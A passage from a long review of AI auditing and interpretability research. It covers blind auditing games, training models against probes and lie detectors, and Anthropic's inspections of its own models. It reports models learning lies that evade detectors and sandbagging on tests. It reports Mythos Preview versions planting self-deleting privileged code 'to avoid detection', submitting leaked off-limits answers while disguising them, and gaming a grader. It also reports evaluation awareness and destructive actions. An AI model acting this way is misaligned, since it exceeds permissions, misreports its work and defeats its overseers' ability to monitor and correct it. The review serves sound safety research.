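The budget wasn't fully equal either. The 25,000 tokens exclude the tools' output, so prompts written by the helper models don't count against it. Nor does the budget include the researchers' earlier work filtering the internal tools' readings in several stages. *AuditBench* has no tool for searching training data, so the Marks game remains the only one of these audits that directly compares data search with inspecting internals.

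### A secret word in a fine-tuned copy

Auditors will often have a verbalizer for a well-known model but need to inspect a modified copy. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the original verbalizer would still work. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without ever saying it. They then ran the released verbalizers, with no further training, on the twelve copies.

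The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. To rule out reconstruction of the nearby text, the researchers also looked at the prompt alone, which was identical for the three copies of a model and contained none of the secret words. The descriptions named the copy's own word at 12 to 25 per cent of prompt positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8 per cent. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

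This is good evidence that a verbalizer can carry over to a lightly modified model, so auditors would not have to train a new verbalizer for each model. However, a single common word is an easy secret to detect. These models are also likely to represent the word throughout the conversation, because they are always hinting at it. A plan that becomes active only in rare circumstances might leave nothing for a verbalizer to read in most transcripts.

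### How far the results apply to real audits

A planted fault may be easier to find than one that develops by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues, who showed that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools fell from 51.3 per cent on the easiest kind of target to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, although each kind had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which kind is closest to a fault in a future model. Sheshadri and colleagues respond by testing tools on many kinds of target. This guards against relying on one training recipe but can't show that any recipe is realistic.

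A planted fault can also be harder to find than one that arises on its own. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models trained to underperform on tests. They point out that a model trained directly to underperform does not need to reason about it in writing, whereas a model that arrived at the strategy on its own might reveal it in its chain of thought.

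Auditors in a game may also know that there is something to find. Every *AuditBench* target has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. A developer would soon stop listening to a real auditor who raised nine false alarms per model. One remedy is to include models without planted faults. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, mixed three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work with two benign ones. A human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, using about 2,100 transcripts per model that an automated agent had generated.

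The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples from the other two, but they got lost among thousands of transcripts, many showing minor misbehaviour. The person found them by reading the worst-scoring transcripts. The test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. One of them wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic.

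Developers trained most of the other targets to hide their faults under questioning, but not to mislead a probe or a verbalizer. Taylor and colleagues came closer to that, with a red team that worked against the auditors and gave some models harmless quirks as decoys. The blue team couldn't reliably tell the underperforming models from the benign ones. Probes gave better evidence than transcripts, but decoy habits such as double negatives caused false alarms. Training on a single correct demonstration recovered the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so it was more useful for restoring hidden abilities than for detecting them.

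In that game, people devised the countermeasures and trained them into the models. None of these models had to work out for itself how to mislead its auditors, so the results don't measure how well a model could do that.

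## Experiments that train a model on readings of its internals

A developer who trains a model to lower its score on a lie-detection probe may unintentionally teach the model to evade the probe. The score falls if the model stops lying, but also if it keeps lying in ways the probe doesn't detect. Evasion occurs when training lowers a detector's reading but the unwanted behaviour remains.

Evasion is a case of Goodhart's law, which Cundy and Gleave (2025) quote in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law leaves open how quickly the measure goes bad and how much the model might improve first. Researchers can train models to escape detectors that read activations, so the practical question is when ordinary training does this by accident.

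### How a reading enters training

The most direct method is to include the probe's score in the loss and let gradients pass through the model's activations. For a linear probe with score $z = w\cdot h + b$, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation $h$ is $w$, so the trainer knows exactly which way to push the activations to lower the score. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026), a post in favour of training on interpretability, predicts that this method will fail. Its example is reward hacking, or earning a reward by cheating on the task. Such a habit probably depends on many parts of the model, but the probe reads only one direction. It is far easier for gradient descent to rotate that direction slightly than to rebuild everything behind the habit.

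A trainer can instead subtract the probe's score from the reward, so that no gradient passes through the probe. Training then strengthens only what the model already does some of the time. In the post's hypothetical example, an accurate probe flags 16 of 32 attempts at a task as cheating. Nearly all the other 16 go unflagged because the model didn't cheat, so training mostly reinforces honest work. This argument is weaker when cheating raises the task reward, because training may then reinforce an undetected cheat more strongly than an honest attempt.

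The detector can also help label preference data, in which each prompt comes with two answers and a label showing which is better. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on these pairs. Other methods first train a reward model to predict the labels, then use it to grade the model's new answers. The detector isn't used in training after the labelling, but the labels still reflect what it missed, and a reward model can learn to miss the same things.

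Finally, a trainer can run the model's text through a frozen copy, whose weights stay fixed, and take the reading there. The model under training can then lower the reading only by changing what it writes, not by rearranging its own activations. But if training gives the model a motive that leaves no trace in its text, the frozen copy can't reveal it, just as a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash couldn't detect information that existed only in Gemini's activations.

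### Training on a probe's score alone

In September 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested the most direct approach, using probes as the only training signal for good behaviour. Their study, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, covers harmfulness and honesty. For harmfulness, they used two models that would answer dangerous requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no safety training for such requests, and the other was a version of Llama 3 8B that could no longer refuse. For honesty, they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers.

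They fitted the harmfulness probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of them harmful, and the probe gave every token of the answers a score $z$. A positive score meant harmful. The loss for each token, known as a hinge loss, was

$$\max(0,\,1+z)$$

A token with $z = 0.5$ has a loss of 1.5. At $z = -0.4$ the probe classes the token as harmless, but the loss is still 0.6 because the score is less than one point below the boundary. The loss reaches zero at $z = -1$ and stays there for lower scores.

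The researchers added a second term, the KL anchor, to keep the model close to its original behaviour on harmless requests. With $p$ as the original model's probability for a token and $q$ as the trained model's, it sums over the possible next tokens:

$$\sum p\,\log\frac{p}{q}$$

Suppose the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the trained model gives each of them 0.5. The sum is about 0.19. The researchers multiplied this term by 16 for Mistral and Qwen and by 4 for Llama. Multiplying by 16 would turn 0.19 into about 3.1, twice the probe loss at $z = 0.5$.

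Training against a frozen probe reduced the probe's loss to zero, but the harmful behaviour remained. On StrongREJECT, a test that scores how much usable help a model gives with harmful requests, every model stayed above 0.40. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had shifted in the same direction, which moved the harmful ones across the probe's fixed boundary. For example, if harmful answers had averaged a score of 2 and harmless ones −1, subtracting 3 from both would give −1 and −4. The loss at those averages would be zero, but the gap between them would still be 3.

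When a probe is frozen in this sense, only its own weights stay fixed. It still reads the activations of the changing model, so it lacks the protection that a frozen copy of the model would provide.

The researchers also tried updating the probe after every training step. They ran the same 1,500 labelled answers through the changed model and refitted the probe to the new activations, so a shift of this kind no longer helped the model. With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially and scores on general ability tests stayed close to the original model's. The probe's direction turned by as much as 90 degrees over 50 steps. Fitting a new probe from scratch each time worked about as well.

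They measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that asks a model what it believes and then checks whether it contradicts that belief under pressure. In one example, a user asks for an article proving that the *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen invented whistleblowers and a declassified memo, while the trained version said that the fossil evidence was overwhelming. The honesty score was 0.47 before training and rose as follows with updated probes:

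| Detector used in training | MASK honesty |
|---|---|
| One linear probe per layer | 0.63 |
| Several non-linear probes per layer | 0.70 |
| Several linear probes per layer | 0.75 |

The versions with several probes counted a token as dishonest if any probe flagged it. The ranking of the three is uncertain because each score comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of nearly 5 points. The researchers also used the MASK scores to choose which step of each run to report, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they would on new prompts. Still, the probes were trained on Liars' Bench conversations in which models were told to deceive, so the improvement did carry over to a different kind of pressure.

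### What the trained models wrote

The harmfulness results look less impressive when the answers are read. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Some answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable. Others were broken text, such as a list of the numbers 1 to 61 in response to a request for advice on fake reviews. At the chosen checkpoints, a large share of the answers were broken text, particularly on Mistral, and at most 1 per cent were outright refusals.

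The researchers point out that the probe loss penalizes harmful-looking activations without specifying what a good response would be. The honesty runs didn't have this problem, and their answers stayed coherent and relevant.

The harmfulness-trained models rarely refused, so they had little refusal behaviour to lose. Removing the refusal mechanism from ordinary Llama 3 8B raised its harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.76. The same procedure changed the scores of the models trained on updated probes by −0.03 to +0.07. These models also did well against standard jailbreaks, but the researchers call this a proof of concept because nobody had designed the attacks with the probes in mind.

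On Mistral, probe training balanced safety and ability better than DPO when both had little data, and about as well with 5,000 pairs of answers. A developer with plenty of labelled pairs might therefore gain little from probe training, at least for harmfulness.

### Whether new probes still worked

After training the models against probes, the researchers fitted new linear probes to them. On held-out examples like those used to train the original probes, the new probes detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. For harmfulness, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, also close to the original. Training against probes had not removed the information a new probe would need.

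The result on MASK, the benchmark that showed the gain in honesty, is much weaker. New probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 for a probe on the original model. Training did little damage to detection, but detection was already poor before training.

The tests also relied on known examples of honest and dishonest answers, so a high AUROC would not rule out a new kind of lie learned in training.

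New probes could also detect harmfulness in the models that had evaded a frozen probe, so an auditor could have caught the problem by fitting a new one. However, the training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty. The researchers leave open whether the method would work under stronger optimization or in other settings.

### What decides between honesty and evasion

Cundy and Gleave studied a lie detector that only helps to label training data. They imagined a developer with many cheap labellers, who miss lies and prefer them to the truth, and a few expensive ones, who can recognize lies. The expensive labellers check a small part of the data, and the developer trains a probe on their labels to flag suspicious answers in the rest.

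The experiment used DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. In one question, an app has shown unsuitable content to children because a filter failed, and the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened; the deceptive answer is no. An answer counted as deceptive only if it contradicted facts given in the prompt.

The probe learned from 5 per cent of the data. For the rest, the researchers simulated the labellers by giving the truth a reward of 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. With $R_t$ as the reward for the truth and $R_d$ as the reward for the lie, the chance that the labellers preferred the lie was

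$$\frac{e^{R_d}}{e^{R_t}+e^{R_d}}$$

The formula gives 73 per cent for an undetected lie. It gives about 12 per cent for a detected lie, although the paper reports 5 per cent.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences in two ways. With DPO, the model learned from the pairs of answers in the dataset. With GRPO, a common form of training by reward, the model wrote its own answers and a reward model graded them.

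When the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, the GRPO models lied in over 85 per cent of their answers. The DPO models lied in fewer than 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, and their lying increased gradually as the detector got worse.

The rewards show that the GRPO models must have learned which lies would escape. If the detector catches a share $t$ of lies, a model that lies without regard to the detector earns an average of

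$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t$$

At $t = 0.7$ this is −0.1, far below the reward of 1 for telling the truth. Indiscriminate lying would get a higher reward than telling the truth only if the detector caught fewer than a third of lies. The GRPO models could do better because they tried many answers and found the kinds of lie that the detector missed. DPO doesn't let a model try out its own answers, so the model has much more trouble learning which lies the detector will miss.

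The amount of deception also depended on the strength of the KL anchor. With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, a weak anchor led to undetected lies in around 90 per cent of answers, while a strong one brought deception close to zero. The anchor mattered much less with a detector that caught about 90 per cent of lies. It kept the model close to a version that was already fairly honest, so it wouldn't give the same protection to a model that started out deceptive. When the anchor was extremely weak, the answers all followed one repetitive template.

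In these experiments, raising the share of lies detected from 68 to 91 per cent also raised the false-alarm rate from about 0.1 to 1 per cent. Each false alarm would go to an expensive labeller, so a developer trying to save money would be tempted to choose the lower detection rate, which led to evasion.

In at least one case, the detector's scores still showed signs of evasion. A GRPO model trained with a detector that caught 57 per cent of lies lied in 93 per cent of its answers. Almost all its answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold could have caught many of the lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

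Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches over 90 per cent of lies, training that limits exploration and strongly constrains the model to stay close to an honest one, and a separate monitor that is not used for labelling. They used only one dataset, simulated the labellers, and tested on the same kind of questions they trained on. It is also unclear whether the results would hold for more capable models, because detectors may become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may also learn to exploit a detector's mistakes from fewer examples.

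Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) used deception probes as rewards or penalties in reinforcement learning. According to *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, their work similarly suggests that training on a probe can teach a model to evade the probe instead of behaving better, depending on the detector, the training algorithm and how tightly the trainer restrains the model.

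### Rewards read from a frozen copy

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to stop Gemma-3-12B from making up facts in long answers. They took their readings from a frozen copy of the model. All of them work at Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in showing that training on internals is useful.

One probe picks out the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates how likely each one is to be false. When the estimate passes 0.7, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes then reward the response, one for good retractions and one for good corrections. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that could search the web, supplied the labels for fitting the probes.

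During training, the reward probes ran on the original Gemma's activations. The researchers multiplied the probe's score by two grades from the original Gemma, one for legibility and one for staying on topic. A correction with a probe score of 0.9 and a legibility grade of 0.1 would earn a reward of at most 0.09, so text that scored high on the probe but made little sense would earn very little.

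The full system reduced false claims by 58 per cent. Of this, 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from fixing or retracting individual claims, and 35 from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the model more careful in the rest of the text. The same monitor and inserted corrections reduced the untrained model's false claims by about 31 per cent. Most of the full system's reduction therefore isn't evidence that training on the probe's reward changed the model.

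The 10-point improvement doesn't look like evasion. The trained model's answers hadn't simply become vaguer, since they averaged 63.4 factual claims, against 63.6 before training. The final test also used Gemini to check the claims, rather than the probes that gave the reward. But Gemini had provided the labels for those probes, using the same prompts and tools. If it consistently labeled some false claims as true, the test could miss those errors too. The researchers did audit some of the results by hand.

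With this method, Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,818 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimated that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000. The probes also seemed to use information that Gemma couldn't express in text. When choosing among 256 possible responses to each false claim, the probes picked successful ones nearly 15 percentage points more often than Gemma did when it graded the responses itself.

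After training, the reward probes worked about as well on the new model's activations as on the original's. The researchers conclude that, in this case, learning the behaviour was easier for the model than evading the probe. They accept that this could change with more training. Made-up facts are also much easier to detect with a frozen copy than deception would be, because the false claim is always in the text.

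### The dispute over training on interpretability

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, argued against this kind of training in 2022. He said that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts pushes it partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad ones that are harder to detect, and so "optimizes against interpretability."

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned the argument into a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on what an inspection technique reveals. Developers need that technique to find out when the model is misbehaving, and training against it would teach the model to hide the misbehavior.

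The main alternative is to keep interpretability tools out of training and use them only for audits. A commenter on *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* explained why internals might deserve this protection. If training on behaviour teaches a model to behave well only on the surface, developers can still check its chain of thought and then its internals. If they also train on the internals and the warning signs disappear, they have nothing deeper to check.

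A commenter on *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* put the choice into numbers. Let $p_c$ be the chance that ordinary training produces a bad model the audit catches, and $p_u$ the chance that it produces one the audit misses. A developer who throws away every caught model and tries again ends up with a bad one with probability

$$\frac{p_u}{1-p_c}$$

With $p_c = 0.3$ and $p_u = 0.1$, this is 0.1 divided by 0.7, or about 14 per cent, so training on the tool would be better only if it produced a bad model less often than that. The post's author objected that real models have a mixture of good and bad tendencies, which training can shift. The formula also ignores the cost of repeated training runs. It still shows what a comparison should measure, but none of these experiments compared training on a probe with using the same probe to reject finished models.

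Neel Nanda argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that critics treat the question of training on internals as settled when it is still open. He argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and he sees no principled reason to allow training on outputs but not on internals. He also doubts that today's tools are good enough to reserve as a final test, since he doesn't yet trust any lie detector. Training on internals could help with properties that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

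Nanda expects the technique to work best when it nudges the model towards one of several easy solutions. If an honest solution is nearly as easy to learn as a dishonest one, the detector only has to make the dishonest one slightly less attractive. But if the model can do the task well only by defeating the detector, training will push it hard towards doing so.

Nanda was more worried about updating a probe during training than about keeping it frozen. A model might evade a frozen probe while a new probe could still read the property, but constant updates could push the model to stop representing the property in any easily readable form. One commenter asked why a model that had shifted its representations in a simple way would go on to hide them completely. Nanda replied that repeated updates put much more pressure on readability itself.

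*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* is some evidence against Nanda's fear, since training against updated probes improved the model's behaviour and new linear probes still worked afterwards. The one sign of the effect he described was that harmfulness became harder to read in some of the later layers when the researchers fitted a completely new probe after every step. They didn't train for long enough to show whether this would spread.

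Some critics were more concerned about who would use the research. One commenter believed that Goodfire planned to sell the technique to frontier AI companies. Nanda doubted this, partly because there were only about five potential customers and they could do the work themselves. The commenter didn't see how else Goodfire's investors expected to profit. Another feared that companies would adopt any method that appeared to stop reward hacking unless someone had already proved that the method taught models to hide it. Nanda answered that outside researchers could test for this, and that finding out how dangerous the technique is should be a high priority.

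### Separating beliefs from desires

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026), Steven Byrnes shares Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz's objection to straightforwardly training language models on the output of interpretability tools. He makes an exception for tools thorough enough to detect any bad thought, but he thinks such tools are unlikely. His defence concerns a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain.

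People can feel distress on learning that a friend is suffering far away. Byrnes infers from this that the brain's reward system responds to what a person believes, which makes it a form of training on internal readings. He thinks this can work because the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately, so the reward changes what the person wants without directly changing the beliefs that produced it. In a language model, by contrast, training on a probe's readings can alter both the behaviour and the representation that the probe reads.

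Byrnes soon corrected part of this argument. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the alarm. If it happens to try the other, the reward will make that plan more likely in future. Separating beliefs from desires stops training from directly creating an undetectable plan, but training can still favour one that already exists. The GRPO models with the lie detector similarly tried many lies and learned to repeat the ones the detector missed.

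Nobody knows how to make the same separation in a language model without losing performance. A commenter suggested applying the interpretability reward only to weights responsible for desires, but acknowledged that such weights might not exist. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks Byrnes's design as the least likely to damage the detector, followed by a frozen copy, an ordinary reward, and finally a loss with gradients through the probe. The updated-probe experiments complicate this ranking because they used gradients through the probe and still improved behaviour.

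### Between a gradient penalty and stopping

A detector is of little use unless someone acts on its alarms, but any action that leads to another model puts some pressure on the detector. A gradient penalty applies that pressure at every training step. Developers apply less if they only use the detector to choose between training methods, and less again if they investigate an alarm and fix its cause, for example by changing the training data. They would apply the least if they stopped development and looked for a different way to build AI. A developer with several different tools could also use some of them during training and save the most reliable for the final audit.

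*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) tentatively favours using more proxies for good behaviour in training, though it accepts that this also rewards misbehaviour that is harder to see. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique?* would allow training on interpretability only as the last stage. It warns that training in new abilities after that could bring back the bad behaviour in a sneakier form. Developers would run their safety tests on the version from before this stage, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. Testing the earlier version keeps the final stage from compromising the audit, but it can't show whether that stage introduced a new problem.

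### How much the signals told the model

The training signals in these experiments carried much less information than the ones Hubinger wanted for an overseer. A gradient through a probe contains a number for every entry in an activation, but with one linear probe, the hinge loss pushes every token that hasn't cleared the margin in the same direction, whatever kind of lie the model is telling. Using 16 probes allows for more directions, but none of them comes with an explanation. In the preference experiment, the detector contributed only a flag on each deceptive answer it caught.

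Prasad and colleagues came closest to giving the model a rich training signal. Their system identified the claim that was probably false, asked the model to address it, and rewarded retractions and corrections separately. But it didn't show why the model had made the claim up, and the reward for each response was a single number.

None of these experiments used circuits or written explanations of activations as a training signal. Nanda describes a related approach, in which researchers remove the directions for unwanted concepts from a model's activations during training. He reports that this worked to some extent in his own research. The method acts on chosen concepts but doesn't give the model an explanation of what went wrong.

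Circuits would be difficult to train on because attribution graphs don't give a satisfying explanation for most prompts. Written explanations often contain false claims, so training could penalize a model for a motive it never had. Even a reliable explanation would lose most of its detail if the trainer reduced it to a score. Nanda leaves open whether training against a probe would damage activation oracles, which matters to developers who want to train with one tool and audit with the other.

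## Developers' inspections of their own frontier models

Anthropic uses transparency tools on its own models before releasing them, mainly to explain behaviour that has puzzled or worried its staff. Nobody planted the faults in these models, as someone does for a blind audit, so the investigators have no list of known faults to compare with their findings. How much a finding can be trusted depends on what else they could check.

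### Two odd behaviours in Claude Opus 4.6

The case of Opus 4.6 answering English prompts in Russian or Arabic is the easiest to believe, because it led to something people could check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted how often the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned each language in the five transcripts. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model eventually switched to and almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the verbalizer wasn't just mentioning languages at random.

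The mentions often began before the prompt contained any plausible clue to the user's background, so the team suspected a fault in training rather than a reasonable guess about the user. They then found training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the answer had not. They doubt they would have thought of the right question to ask an activation oracle. Retraining without the faulty examples would be a stronger test of the cause than finding them.

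The second case looked more like dishonesty. An automated audit had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, researchers gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a code tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately.

According to the verbalizer's descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then went back to that answer. The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive anyone.

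They checked the account with an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the problem, and the model attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's. This is good evidence for the account of where the number came from. The claim that there was no plan to deceive is weaker, since it relies on the absence of such a plan from the verbalizer's earlier output, and verbalizers omit things.

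### What Claude Mythos Preview did not write down

The false "no macros" variable, which the verbalizer described as a trick on a grader, came from one of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. Anthropic's system card for the model, the report accompanying its release, describes two more cases of concealment. Both occurred while staff were using earlier versions for coding, and Anthropic hasn't seen this behaviour in the final version.

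In one case, the model needed to edit files it had no permission to change. It put code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and it designed the code to remove itself afterwards. According to a comment in the code, the removal would keep later file comparisons clean, which is a plausible reason. But features related to strategic manipulation were active as the model ran the cleanup, and the verbalizer described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

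In the other case, the answer the model needed was in a set of database records, and its instructions put those records off limits. The model wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, so this was probably an accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became active after the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked figure and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

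A person reading the transcripts could have caught much of this. The model called its workaround "sneaky" and wrote that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The activation readings added evidence that the search was an accident and that the explanation given for the cleanup was an excuse. Two tools gave the same result, though both read activations from the same model on the same text.

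The macro case is different because the model's reasoning about a grader appeared nowhere in its text. Anthropic had already checked Opus 4.6's written reasoning for encoded content, but such a check can't find reasoning that the model never writes down. This limit is the best argument for reading a model's internals as well as its transcripts.

Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that Anthropic's interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

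### Features that were hard to act on

A feature can be relevant to bad behaviour without being a good target to train against. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched for credentials it hadn't been given. When Anthropic researchers weakened a feature for "unsafe and risky code" at that point, the model continued the task by ordinary means without considering the search. When they strengthened the feature moderately, the search also became less common, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused.

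Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad, so a high reading could come before either a transgression or a refusal. If so, penalizing the feature during training might weaken the model's tendency to refuse.

Anthropic also tried to identify which misbehaviour came from post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. Researchers cut transcripts off just before a bad action and had both the pretrained model and the finished model continue them. Cheating on tasks and overeager behaviour were more common in the finished model, while deception and destructive actions were slightly less common.

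The internal tools didn't explain these changes well. The effect of a single feature often changed during training, and the researchers found no clear link between a feature's effect and how much its activity had shifted. In some cases, a plain text search of the training data for key phrases or commands from the bad behaviour turned up examples that had rewarded something very similar. Unlike in the language-switching case, the researchers didn't need a reading of the model's internals to know what to search for.

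Sparse autoencoder features were more useful for monitoring large amounts of text, which takes too much compute with a verbalizer. An unofficial summary of the system card, *Section 4b*, describes an automated pipeline that periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and checked them using features for reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.

### Suspecting a test without saying so

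Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. Developers can count the cases where a model writes that it may be in a test, which they call verbalized awareness, but they can detect unverbalized awareness only by inspecting the model's internals.

Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a blackmail test much like the one it gave Sonnet 4.5. In one transcript, the model chose not to blackmail anyone, and nothing it wrote suggested that it doubted the scenario was real. But the verbalizer's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

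To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript. A language model then graded the descriptions, and a transcript counted as aware if any description referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. This agreement shows that the grader could interpret the descriptions, but not that the descriptions were true.

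Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the team changed things that should raise or lower its suspicion and checked whether the measured rate of suspicion rose or fell as expected. They first compared tests with real use. The measured rate was above 5 per cent on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced any suspicion. In internal coding sessions, the rate was 4 per cent (two of 50), and both transcripts were conversations about designing tests.

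They also asked Claude to rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. One test question listed measurements from an unknown compound and asked which of four substances it was. The rewritten version was phrased as a request from a chemist who had just made something in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven tests, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

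The experiments with rewritten prompts don't rule out that the verbalizer might have recognized the style of an exam question from the activation and mentioned a benchmark, even if the model wasn't treating the question as a test. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the text the same and pushed the activations towards or away from a direction for "this is a test". The measurement changed in the expected direction each time. But because the researchers had added that concept to the activations, a verbalizer could detect it whether or not it functions as a belief in the model.

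The verbalizer's results can be partly checked on the blackmail test, where the model often wrote that it suspected a test. At least on this test, the verbalizer undercounted awareness, detecting it in fewer of those transcripts than a reader of the text did. A sample of fifty random tokens can easily miss a short remark in a long reply, but even the descriptions at tokens right beside the remark did not mention it.

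### Reading the rates

Anthropic reports its figures for evaluation awareness in different units, so they are easy to misread. For Opus 4.6, it gives rates on two tests and in ordinary Claude.ai conversations from users who had allowed training on their data. The rates for Mythos Preview come from its system card.

| Model and setting | What Anthropic counted | Share showing awareness |
|---|---|---|
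| Opus 4.6, test for destructive actions while coding | Transcripts | 16% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | Problems | 26% |
| Opus 4.6, real Claude.ai use | Transcripts | Under 1% |
| Mythos Preview, automated behavioural audits | Single turns, including verbalized cases | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview, the same audits | Separate conversations, unverbalized only | 28.7% |
| Mythos Preview, internal coding sessions | Single turns | About 0.3% |

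For Opus 4.6, one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If a share $q$ of tokens produced such a description, independently of one another, the share of transcripts flagged would be

$$1-(1-q)^{50}$$

If stray mentions occurred at 1 token in 1,000, they would flag nearly 5 per cent of transcripts, and at 6 in 1,000 they would flag 26 per cent. The Opus 4.6 rates are therefore better for comparing settings than for estimating how strongly the model suspected a test, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say.

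For Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed audits that told the model about a test, then read only the first token of each of the model's turns. A further 9.4 per cent of turns were too ambiguous to classify. The share of conversations marked as suspicious (28.7 per cent) is higher than the share of turns (7.6 per cent) largely because one suspicious turn is enough to mark a whole conversation. The figure for conversations matches the rate of about 29 per cent given in *Evaluation Awareness*, another page of the unofficial summary.

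Anthropic also built a probe for evaluation awareness, but it was noisy and correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's results, although two measures of the same thing should agree more closely. The researchers had more confidence in transcripts that both methods flagged, such as one in which a credit union customer hinted at suicide. The model wrote about the customer as a person in distress and gave details of a crisis line, while the verbalizer described the conversation as a safety test.

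The difference between tests and real use is still large. Anthropic found only seven aware turns among about 2,700 in its internal coding sessions. But those sessions were mostly ordinary work, and Anthropic warns that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes. Part of the difference may arise because the tests are dramatic.

### Whether the suspicion changes what models do

Anthropic has tested whether a model behaves well only because it recognises an evaluation, by suppressing the internal directions for evaluation awareness and rerunning its behavioural tests. In an earlier version of Mythos Preview, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions and misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This suggests that the model's good test results did not depend entirely on recognising the tests.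 If evaluation awareness also lies along directions the researchers didn't suppress, they would underestimate its effect.

The question became more pressing in November 2026 with Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

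Anthropic had by then adopted a new measure, in which an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the tools' readings connect the model's awareness of a test to a particular choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by a writer who posts as cheema, gives the share of transcripts scoring 6 or more as 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2, 36 for Opus 5.5, 35 for Mythos 5.1 and 32 for Opus 5.

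cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is a fair complaint. A model that suspects a test might refuse something it would otherwise do, or might go along with a request because it thinks the consequences aren't real. Both would count towards the 43 per cent, but they would have opposite implications for how far to trust the audit.

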